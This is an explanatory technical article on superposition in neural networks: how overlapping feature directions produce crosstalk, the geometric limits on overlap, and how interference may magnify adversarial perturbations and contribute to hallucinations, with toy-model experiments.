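# Interference between superposed features as a cause of model errors and adversarial examples

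## Features, overlap and the three kinds of error in question

In neural networks, interference is the part of one feature's signal that comes from other features. It appears when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Since 2022, several groups have argued that interference explains some network errors. They began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that makes a network err. Later work added two failures of language models, hallucinations and false associations. Most of this research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

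### Activation vectors and feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector, h. If the layer has m neurons, h has m entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

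A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value for how strongly the property is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of furriness. During training, the network may come to dedicate one direction in activation space to furriness. The further the activation vector h extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry. The direction for feature i is called its feature direction and is written w_i.

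A direction can also stand for a single object. Anthropic researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and it responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers forced the direction's value to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by saying it was the bridge. So the direction affected the model's behavior and did not merely correlate with the bridge.

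When several features are active at once, their directions add up, each scaled by its feature's value a_i:

h = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

That sum is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. One possible counterexample is the days of the week, which some language models seem to arrange on a circle in a plane instead of giving each day its own direction. This counterexample is disputed because ordinary one-directional features can also form a circle when a layer compresses them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

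The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the work that started this line of research, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively favoured defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The ambiguity isn't a problem in a small model with artificial data, because the experimenter chooses the features. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the features, and nobody can calculate how much they overlap without knowing their directions.

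### Why a layer may need more features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. A network can read the value along one orthogonal direction without picking up anything from the others. But m is often much smaller than the number of things the network has to distinguish. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes from a vector of 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model, scores more than 128,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

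Networks can get past the limit by letting directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues gave two mathematical reasons to think this could work. First, the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Second, one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if most of the numbers are zero, a result from a branch of signal processing called compressed sensing. Features plausibly meet this condition, called sparsity, because only a small number k of the n features are active on any one input. A paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, for example, would activate few features related to quantum physics.

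In the definition Shi and colleagues use, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and some single decoding procedure can still recover every feature's value to within a stated error. Overlap alone is not enough, because a layer's features can overlap so much that their values can't be recovered.

### The readout equation

A later layer has to get a feature's value back out of h. The simplest way is to project h onto the feature's direction, which means taking the inner product w_i · h. Suppose each direction has length one. Putting the sum for h into the projection and multiplying out gives

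w_i · h = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (w_i · w_j)

The first term is feature i's own value, which is the desired signal. The remaining terms are interference, or crosstalk. Each other feature contributes its value times its overlap with feature i, where the overlap is the inner product w_i · w_j. A feature therefore interferes only when it is active and its direction is not orthogonal to that of feature i.

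A trained network can read a feature along a direction v_i that differs from the direction w_i along which it wrote the feature. The error then depends on the overlaps between v_i and each w_j, as Shi and colleagues note. A good choice of v_i can lower the error, but no choice can remove all the crosstalk for all features when n exceeds m.

A network's second defence against crosstalk is a threshold, usually the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. If the network first subtracts a small constant (a negative bias), the ReLU also removes small positive crosstalk, but this also shrinks the true values a little.

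This defence fails when many small contributions add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the bias is −0.2 and feature i is absent, one active feature with value 1 and overlap 0.05 adds 0.05 to the readout, and the threshold removes it. Ten features with the same overlap and values of only 0.5 add 0.25, which exceeds the threshold, so feature i appears active. Ordinary inputs seldom produce ten contributions of the same sign, but an attacker can deliberately search for one that does. This is the core of Gorton and Lewis's (2025) argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They add that the attacker can do this at every layer, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

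### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. It has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an overlap of −1/2. Feature values cannot be negative, and the readout is a projection followed by a ReLU with no bias. The first and last rows below are their cases, and the middle two follow from the same arithmetic.

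| Feature values | Projections on w_1, w_2, w_3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, all the crosstalk is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the network recovers the feature exactly from two dimensions, whatever its strength. When two are active, each reduces the other's recovered value, and a weak feature beside a strong one disappears altogether. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the zero vector, which is also what an empty input produces.

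The two-feature errors come from a crude readout. If at most two features were ever active, a better procedure could still recover the right values from h. No later layer can correct the error in the last row, because two different inputs produce the same activation vector.

In this arrangement, interference can only hide features that are present, but positive overlap can also make absent features appear active. Elhage and colleagues found small trained models that arrange five features in a plane as a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31 and more distant ones by about −0.81. If two features that are not neighbours are each active at strength 1, projecting onto the feature directions gives about 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the feature between them, which is absent from the input. A bias large enough to remove the false feature would also remove both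 real ones, because their values are lower.

### Mixed neurons are not proof of overlap

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, in neural networks. Superposition produces such neurons because n features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only m neurons, with m less than n. Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, but the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat the two ideas as one.

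Neurons can respond to several features even when those features do not interfere. If two features are stored in two neurons, one each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, their coordinates become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features and looks polysemantic when inspected on its own. But the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so projecting onto either one recovers its feature exactly, with no crosstalk. Only overlap between feature directions can cause the errors discussed here, and counting polysemantic neurons does not measure that overlap.

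To find the directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activation vectors of the first. It rebuilds each vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set, and researchers take those directions as estimates of the features. Sparse autoencoders are useful, but the features they find are weak evidence for superposition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

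Stevinson and colleagues call superposition the norm in widely deployed architectures. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from looking at different layers. At the output layer, there are more classes or tokens than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and researchers can inspect the weights directly. Even so, treating each token as a feature is the researcher's choice. In the middle layers, where a model would combine facts and concepts, researchers have to estimate both the features and their overlaps.

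### The errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. For example, a photograph of a cat with faint noise added still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier labels it something else. Formally, the attacker fixes a small distance ε and looks for an input within ε of the original that the model labels differently.

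Most attackers use a gradient attack to find adversarial examples. The loss is a number measuring how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever the input ends up more than ε from the original, moves it back within that distance. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly.

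A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a wrong answer only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. This excludes errors about facts the model never learned.

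A false association is a link a model makes between two things that the task or the facts do not support. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses surnames and nationality as its standard example. A model whose training data link names ending in "-kov" to Russia may confidently state that an unfamiliar person with such a name was born there. This error comes from a pattern in the data and would not require features to overlap. An association caused by interference should instead link things that the data never linked.

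In practice, errors from interference can be hard to distinguish from errors caused by correlations in the data. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features in language models overlap according to their meaning. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference reinforces the right answer. A correlation in the data may therefore become an overlap between features in the layer, which helps on most inputs but can mislead the model when the correlation doesn't hold.

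### From adversarial examples to other errors

The link between superposition and errors began as a side remark in interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues observed that in a model without superposition, a feature's output depends only on that feature, while superposition adds small weights on the others. They wrote that these weights "create an obvious way for an adversary to attack", and an experiment on their small models supported this. They hesitated to say how much this explains in real networks, since other theories account for adversarial examples without superposition.

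Others have since made stronger claims. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the more modest claim that it is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable to them. In work on language, *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) models a hallucination as two or more stored facts interfering to produce a plausible but false memory, and Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss of facts during fine-tuning to overlapping representations. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the angles between concepts to predict which combinations of them a language model will get wrong.

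For each kind of error, whether interference can cause it is a separate question from whether it does so in the networks people actually use. A proof or a small model with known features can settle the first question. The second is much harder, because a clean test would require changing the overlap in a working model, holding everything else fixed and counting the errors. Gorton and Lewis could not do this in real models and relied on indirect measures. Crosstalk inside a layer also may not survive to the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that six language models respond more strongly to changes along single feature directions than to changes along mixtures of them, as one would expect if later layers filter out part of the interference.

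## Theory: how much overlap is unavoidable and what it costs

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, geometry sets a minimum for the total overlap between their directions. Training can influence which features overlap, but it can't reduce the total below that minimum. For example, the output layer of Llama 3 8B has m = 4,096 dimensions and about n = 128,000 tokens. The calculations here treat each token as a feature and give every feature a direction of length one. Real token vectors vary in length and need not spread out evenly, so the results illustrate the scale of the effect and are not measurements of the model.

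### Random directions

Directions chosen at random tend to have small overlaps. If w_i is a fixed unit vector and w_j is a unit vector equally likely to point in any direction, we can rotate the space so that w_i lies along the first coordinate axis. The overlap w_i · w_j is then the first coordinate of w_j. The squares of w_j's m coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/m. The typical size of the overlap is therefore 1/√m, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.0156.

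Much larger overlaps are rare. To show this, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use random directions whose coordinates are all either +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap of two such directions is the average of m coin flips worth +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such averages stray from zero, gives

P(|w_i · w_j| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−mμ²/2)

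for any chosen limit μ. Among n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds the limit is no greater than the sum of the chances for the separate pairs (the union bound), and that sum is less than n² exp(−mμ²/2). If this number is at most one, some arrangement keeps every overlap within μ. That is true for every n up to

exp(mμ²/4)

so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, the formula allows about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to roughly 780 million. Keeping 4,096 dimensions and raising the limit to 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷.

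The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, proved in 1984, is a more general result of the same kind. One can map any N points into a space whose dimension grows only with log N while nearly preserving every distance between them. If each feature has its own axis in an n-dimensional space, we can apply the lemma to the origin and the ends of the axes, mapping them into m dimensions. Distances determine angles, so the axes remain almost at right angles. The lemma limits only the overlap between pairs of directions, though. An activation vector is a sum of many, and Shi and colleagues point out that small pairwise overlaps don't guarantee that a network can recover the terms of such a sum.

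### The minimum total overlap

A trained network can't make the total overlap much smaller than it would be by chance, as a short derivation shows. The derivation starts with the n × n matrix G of all the overlaps, whose entry in row i and column j is w_i · w_j.

1. Each direction has length one, so the diagonal entries of G are all 1 and their sum, the trace, is n. The trace also equals the sum of G's eigenvalues, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main axes.
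2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero. None is negative.
3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m numbers that add up to n have squares that add up to at least n²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of this sum. Subtracting it leaves the overlaps between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

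The sum counts every pair twice. For five features in a plane the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, which the regular pentagon attains. An arrangement attains the minimum when all m eigenvalues are equal. In matrix form the condition is W Wᵀ = (n/m) I, where W has the feature directions as its columns and I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame. Informally, its directions are spread evenly through the space.

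Dividing the minimum by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that average, which is the Welch bound:

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For the Llama numbers, the Welch bound is about 0.0154, and a typical random overlap is 0.0156. The best possible arrangement has only about 3% less total squared overlap than a random one. So when a layer holds many times more features than dimensions, rearranging their directions can barely reduce the total. Training can still affect which features overlap, for instance by giving overlapping directions to features that seldom occur together. It can also shorten the directions of unimportant features or drop those features, since the bound applies only to directions of length one.

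### Crosstalk on ordinary inputs

Suppose 100 features are active, each with value 1, and a later layer reads a feature that is absent. The readout should be zero, but it is the sum of 100 small overlaps, each typically about 0.0156 in size. On an ordinary input, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical crosstalk of √100 × 0.0156, or about 0.16. For k active features of value 1 in m dimensions, the typical crosstalk is √(k/m). If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, the crosstalk would be 1.56, which is more than the signal of 1 from an active feature.

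Crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.16 will rarely make any one absent feature appear active, but there are nearly 128,000 absent features. A threshold at 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution exceeds that about 0.07% of the time, so roughly 88 absent features would appear active alongside the 100 real ones. With about 55 active features, the expected number of false ones falls to one. Random crosstalk is therefore manageable up to a certain number of active features, beyond which false activations increase rapidly.

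### Crosstalk under attack

An attacker doesn't have to wait for the signs to line up. Suppose the attacker can change every feature value, by amounts δ_1, …, δ_n, as long as the overall size √(δ_1² + … + δ_n²) stays within a budget e. This is called an L2 budget. The readout of feature i then changes by

Σ_j δ_j (w_i · w_j)

where the sum includes feature i itself, whose overlap with its own direction is 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the best choice makes each δ_j proportional to the overlap w_i · w_j. Elhage and colleagues used this attack on their small models. It changes the readout by

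e × √(Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²)

When the directions are evenly spread, W Wᵀ = (n/m) I, so the sum under the root is n/m for every feature. An attacker can therefore move any readout by up to e√(n/m). Without overlap, only feature i's own change affects its readout, so the attacker can move it by at most e.

In the Llama example n/m is 31.25, so the attacker can move the readout by about 5.6e. A budget of e = 0.09 is enough to push the readout of an absent feature i from 0 to a threshold of 0.5. Without overlap, the attacker would need a budget of 0.5. An input with 100 features at value 1 has length 10, so the attack changes it by less than 1% of its length. Feature i itself rises by only 0.016, and each of the others changes by around 0.00025. Nearly all of the effect comes from the tiny changes to the other features.

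A random change of size e typically moves the readout by only e/√m, or 0.016e, which is about 358 times less than the attack moves it. That ratio is √n whether or not the features overlap, because it comes from the number of features an attacker can coordinate. Overlap magnifies the effects of both the attack and random changes by a factor of 5.6.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier, where the attacker must raise one class's score relative to another's. Stevinson and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, the best L2 attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference of the two class directions. For evenly spread directions, the factor is again √(n/m).

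Changing the linear readout doesn't help in this case. When features vary equally and independently and their directions are evenly spread, Shi and colleagues' formula for the readout with the least average error reduces to multiplying every projection by m/n. This shrinks the crosstalk and the true signal by the same factor, so the attack is just as large relative to the signal.

### What the attack calculation assumes

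The calculation's most important assumption is that inputs can change features independently. This is true by design in the small models of Elhage and colleagues, because each input number is a feature value. Someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of feature changes those pixels can produce. If they can't produce the combination the attack needs, the factor will be smaller than √(n/m). Earlier layers can also turn small pixel changes into large feature changes, which makes the budget e larger. The formula therefore describes only the effect of overlap and doesn't predict how vulnerable a real classifier is.

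If feature values can't be negative, an attacker can raise an absent feature but not lower it, so the attacker can use only absent features whose overlap with the target is positive. When half the overlaps are positive, the factor in the Llama example drops from 5.6 to about 4.0.

A threshold placed after the readout blocks attacks below a minimum size, but larger attacks are still magnified. A threshold can also hide a vulnerability from attackers who rely on gradients. In the sparsest models of Elhage and colleagues, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, so gradients were little help in finding attacks, and the researchers had to calculate the best attack directly.

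A threshold placed before the features enter the layer is a much stronger defence. Absent features then stay at zero under small changes, so the attacker can move only the active ones. To use the absent features, the attacker would first have to push them over their thresholds. With 100 active features, the largest change to an absent feature's readout falls from 5.6e to about 0.16e. How much of the factor remains in a real network therefore depends on whether small changes to the input leave absent features at zero, which geometry alone doesn't determine.

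The result also depends on how the budget limits the attacker. Attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel separately. If an attacker could similarly change every feature by up to some small amount, with no limit on the total, random overlaps in the Llama example would let them move the readout by about 1,600 times that amount.

### Why a network would accept overlap

Given these costs, one might expect training to avoid overlap by keeping only the m most important features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when it pays to do otherwise. They define the capacity of feature i as

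C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where |w_i| is the length of the direction. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and 0 for a feature that the layer leaves out, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. Two features on opposite ends of one line have capacity 1/2 each, and the five features of a pentagon have 2/5 each.

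For directions of length one, the denominator is the same sum that appeared in the attack, so an attacker with budget e can move the readout of feature i by e/√C_i. A feature with a dimension to itself does not magnify the attack. But dimensions are limited, so the other features lose whatever capacity one feature gains. If the directions are evenly spread, every feature has capacity m/n and the factor is √(n/m). Other arrangements can protect selected features, but the average of the squared factor over all features is always at least n/m. Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their small models closely followed n/m.

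To see which arrangement training should prefer, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network with a known task. The correct output is a weighted sum of squared feature values, where the weight v_i is the feature's importance. The network has m neurons, each of which squares a mixture of the features. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

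The first sum is the error from representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second is the error from overlap. Scherlis and colleagues call the second the loss from "hallucinated correlations", because the network's output depends on products of two features that don't appear in the correct answer. These false associations arise in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and they have no direct connection to the false statements that language models make.

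The balance between the two sums depends on the kurtosis, κ, which is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally strong. A feature that is active on one input in 100, with values of +10 or −10, has a kurtosis of 100. The loss then weights errors in representing the feature by 99 and overlap by only 2. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the best network gives each feature either a full dimension or none. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. At a kurtosis of 100, these are features with between about 2% and 100% of the importance needed for a full dimension.

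In this model, overlap is the best use of too few dimensions, not a failure of training. Elhage and colleagues likewise argue that, in their setting, even a model with unlimited sparse data would do best by superposing features, so more data of the same kind would not remove the vulnerability. In both cases, the loss is an average over ordinary inputs, so inputs that only an attacker would produce barely affect it.

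### How many features can be active at once

Capacity describes how directions are arranged but doesn't guarantee that a later layer can read anything accurately. Several theorems do give such guarantees, but the layer widths they require differ, mainly because they cover different inputs and readouts.

Garg and colleagues ask for one linear readout that works on every input with at most k active features. The feature values lie between −1 and 1, and no readout may be off by more than a tolerance τ. A sufficient condition is to keep every overlap below τ/k, since k active features then add less than τ in total even if all their signs agree. Putting μ = τ/k into the formula for random directions gives a width of order

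(k²/τ²) log n

The number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the total number of features and the square of the number active at once. With the constants from the proof and a tolerance of 0.5, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 features is guaranteed to support reading every combination of up to four active features.

No other arrangement of features can do much better, because Garg and colleagues also prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The proof constructs an input that makes the readout fail. If a layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of its features contains a pair that interferes by more than τ/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has 2k such interferers. At least k of these push its readout in the same direction, so activating those k together creates an adversarial input that pushes the error past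 the tolerance. For random directions in the Llama example, activating about eight well-chosen features is enough to raise an absent feature's readout to 0.5, while activating 55 features picked at random produces about one false detection among all the absent ones.

A bias followed by a ReLU doesn't change this scaling. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either on or off and a readout that only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. A ReLU can still remove many errors on typical inputs, as the three-direction example showed, but it can't fix the errors on the worst inputs.

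The analysis by Garg and colleagues also complicates the measurement of interference in real networks, because a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one it wrote it in. They construct a layer in which all the written directions are nearly parallel, yet every feature remains readable. They add one long vector to all the written directions and a different, nearly orthogonal one to all the reading directions. The construction fails when all the vectors must have lengths close to one. Still, a large overlap between two written directions does not by itself prove that one feature disturbs the other.

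Two other results allow many more active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, keeps the linear readout but drops the demand that it work on every input. He fixes a set of k active features first and only then draws the directions at random. Without added noise, all readouts are accurate to within τ with probability at least 1 − p if

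m ≥ (2k/τ²) ln(2n/p)

The width now grows with k rather than k², because independent overlaps mostly cancel. In the Llama example with a tolerance of 0.5, this covers 30 active features with 99% probability, while the guarantee for every combination covers four. Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, with 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation of the crosstalk predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

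Detecting features correctly from accurate readouts also requires a threshold above the crosstalk of every absent feature and below the weakened signal of every active one. Such a threshold may not exist if some active features are weak. The guarantee in Vompa's theorem also does not cover attackers, who pick the features after seeing the directions.

The other result, from compressed sensing, covers every input with at most k active features at a width of only about k log(n/k), but it requires a nonlinear readout. The decoder selects, from all the sets of feature values that could have produced the activation vector h, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable feature directions, including most random ones, this recovers the true values exactly. However, it requires solving an optimization problem for every input, which a single layer of a network can't do.

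Several layers together might approximate such a decoder. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out step-by-step algorithms like this, but he calls the link to real language models speculative. He also trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and replaced the real activations with their reconstructions. With a one-step encoder, the model's prediction loss rose by about 0.100. With an encoder that finds features one at a time and subtracts each before looking for the next, it rose by only 0.041. With a different method that used 16 rounds of refinement, it rose by 0.132. A better decoder can thus extract more from the same activations, but Vompa tested only decoders he had added, not how Qwen's own later layers use the activations.

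### Computing with overlapping features

Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which takes far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a simple case in which each new feature is the AND of two old ones, active only when both are. Storing q such features takes as few as log q neurons, up to a constant factor, but computing them takes at least about √(q log q).

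The lower bound comes from counting parameter settings. A network design that can produce q outputs in any order needs a different setting for each order, and specifying one of them takes about q log q bits. A few layers of m neurons each have on the order of m² weights, so if every weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least about √(q log q). This means m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, although they can store exponentially many. The limit holds even if the network errs on a fixed fraction of test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that the bound applies to a design flexible enough for every task in the family. A network that performs only one task may need fewer neurons.

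Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit. For most features, it assigns each AND its own small random set of neurons and sends both inputs there. With a bias of −1, two active inputs give 1, one gives 0 and none gives −1, so after the ReLU only a true AND gives a positive output. Different ANDs share some neurons, which creates crosstalk, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes it completely, so errors don't build up when such blocks are chained. This works when at most two input features are active. For v active features, the width grows by a factor of about v2^v log n, where v2^v is 10,240 for ten active features.

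In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of n features at once. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of features and responds when at least two of them are active. To read one AND, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. For a fixed number of active features, a width of √n is enough, up to logarithmic factors. But in the simpler version where the inputs don't overlap, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the required width grows with n, but we can infer little from it about networks of realistic size.

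Small errors are more dangerous in computation than in storage, because the next layer computes with them. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear readout can separate two features correctly but with margins too small for any further layer to make their AND separable. They insert layers between steps to correct the feature values. With this correction, a deep network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. These failures are harmless if inputs arrive at random, but the result gives no protection against someone who searches for the inputs that fail.

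### Inputs that the guarantees leave out

The results differ in the inputs they cover as well as in the widths they require. The table omits constants and the dependence on the tolerance.

| Result | Width | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vompa, linear readout | k log n | k features chosen before the random directions, with high probability |
| Garg and colleagues, linear readout | k² log n | Every input with at most k active features |
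| Compressed sensing, optimization | k log(n/k) | Every input with at most k active features |
| Adler and Shavit, q ANDs | √q log q | Every input with at most two active features |
| Hänni and colleagues, ANDs of all pairs | √n times powers of log n | Every input with at most k active features, for fixed k |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits of width c | c^(2/3) times powers of log c, for fixed k | All but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs |

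Training provides a weaker guarantee than any of these. Hänni and colleagues distinguish between features that a readout recovers accurately on every input and features that it recovers with a small expected error. The small models of Elhage and colleagues are trained to minimize expected error, so they meet only the second standard. A rare combination of features can have a very large error and barely affect the average.

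Every guarantee in the table also limits the number of active features, and some such limit is unavoidable. Any m + 1 directions in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side gives two different sets of feature values with the same activation vector. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, there are therefore always two inputs, each with at most 4,097 active features, that no decoder can tell apart. The three directions in a plane are an example with m = 2.

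The L2 attack falls outside the guarantees for the same reason. It changes almost all 128,000 features by tiny amounts, so the resulting input isn't sparse, though it is very close to a sparse one. If the feature directions are evenly spread, these changes together shift the layer by exactly e√(n/m) along w_i, just as a real increase in feature i would. A later layer that receives only h can't distinguish the two, whatever decoder it uses. A decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation would even choose the wrong one, because a single active feature is sparser than 128,000 slight changes.

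## Experiments on small models whose features are known

In a small model with artificial data, researchers can choose the features, read each feature's direction from the weights and calculate exactly how much the directions overlap. They can also raise or lower the amount of superposition and check whether the model becomes easier or harder to attack. Most of these experiments use an autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

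### The autoencoder

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The model compresses them into m dimensions and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, so multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ projects h onto each of them. The bias b and the ReLU then remove some of the interference between features. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by feature importance.

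Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active. When the data are dense, a model with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance gives the two most important features orthogonal directions and drops the other three. At a sparsity of 80% it keeps four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it keeps all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a model with m dimensions keeps only the m most important features, no matter how sparse the data are.

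*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that, with suitable weights and biases, a model of this form can identify exactly which features are active when only a few are active, no matter which ones. Rescaling the outputs largely corrects for the shrinkage that the negative bias causes. Like the earlier guarantees, this result covers only sparse inputs, so it doesn't extend to the attacks.

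### Why sparsity controls superposition

If only one feature is active, with value 1, the loss summed over all the choices of that feature is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the error in the active feature, and the second is the interference that makes absent features appear active. Negative overlaps add nothing to the second sum, so they cause errors only when several features are active at once, which happens less often as the data become sparser.

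The simplest arrangement with negative overlap is an antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension and have opposite directions. Their projections are x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1. If only one feature is active, the model recovers both values exactly. If both are active, it underestimates the larger value by the smaller one and outputs zero for the smaller one. For the random values used here, the expected squared error is p²/3.

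The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the average value of the other. This gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4.

| Density p | Error if the features share a dimension | Error if the model drops one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

It is better for a pair of features to share a dimension when their density p is below 4/7, or equivalently when 1/p exceeds 1.75. This threshold agrees well with the results of Gorton and Lewis, whose trained models began to show superposition when 1/p was about 1.7. Shi and colleagues make a similar comparison for features that are either on or off. They also show that a readout without the ReLU can explain at most half of the variance of each feature in such a pair, however sparse the data are.

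Elhage and colleagues measure superposition by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions and dividing by m. Learned features have lengths near 1 and dropped ones near 0, so the result is roughly the number of learned features per dimension. The measure depends on using the same W for writing and reading, which fixes the scale of the weights. In many ordinary networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the measure for the first layer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the measure only as a baseline for small models, because Elhage and colleagues intended it for features of equal importance.

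### Antipodal pairs and features that occur together

In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features represented per dimension stays at two over a wide range of sparsity. Over that range, the model arranges its features in antipodal pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports two nearly antipodal pairs in a trained model, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 (−1 means exactly opposite).

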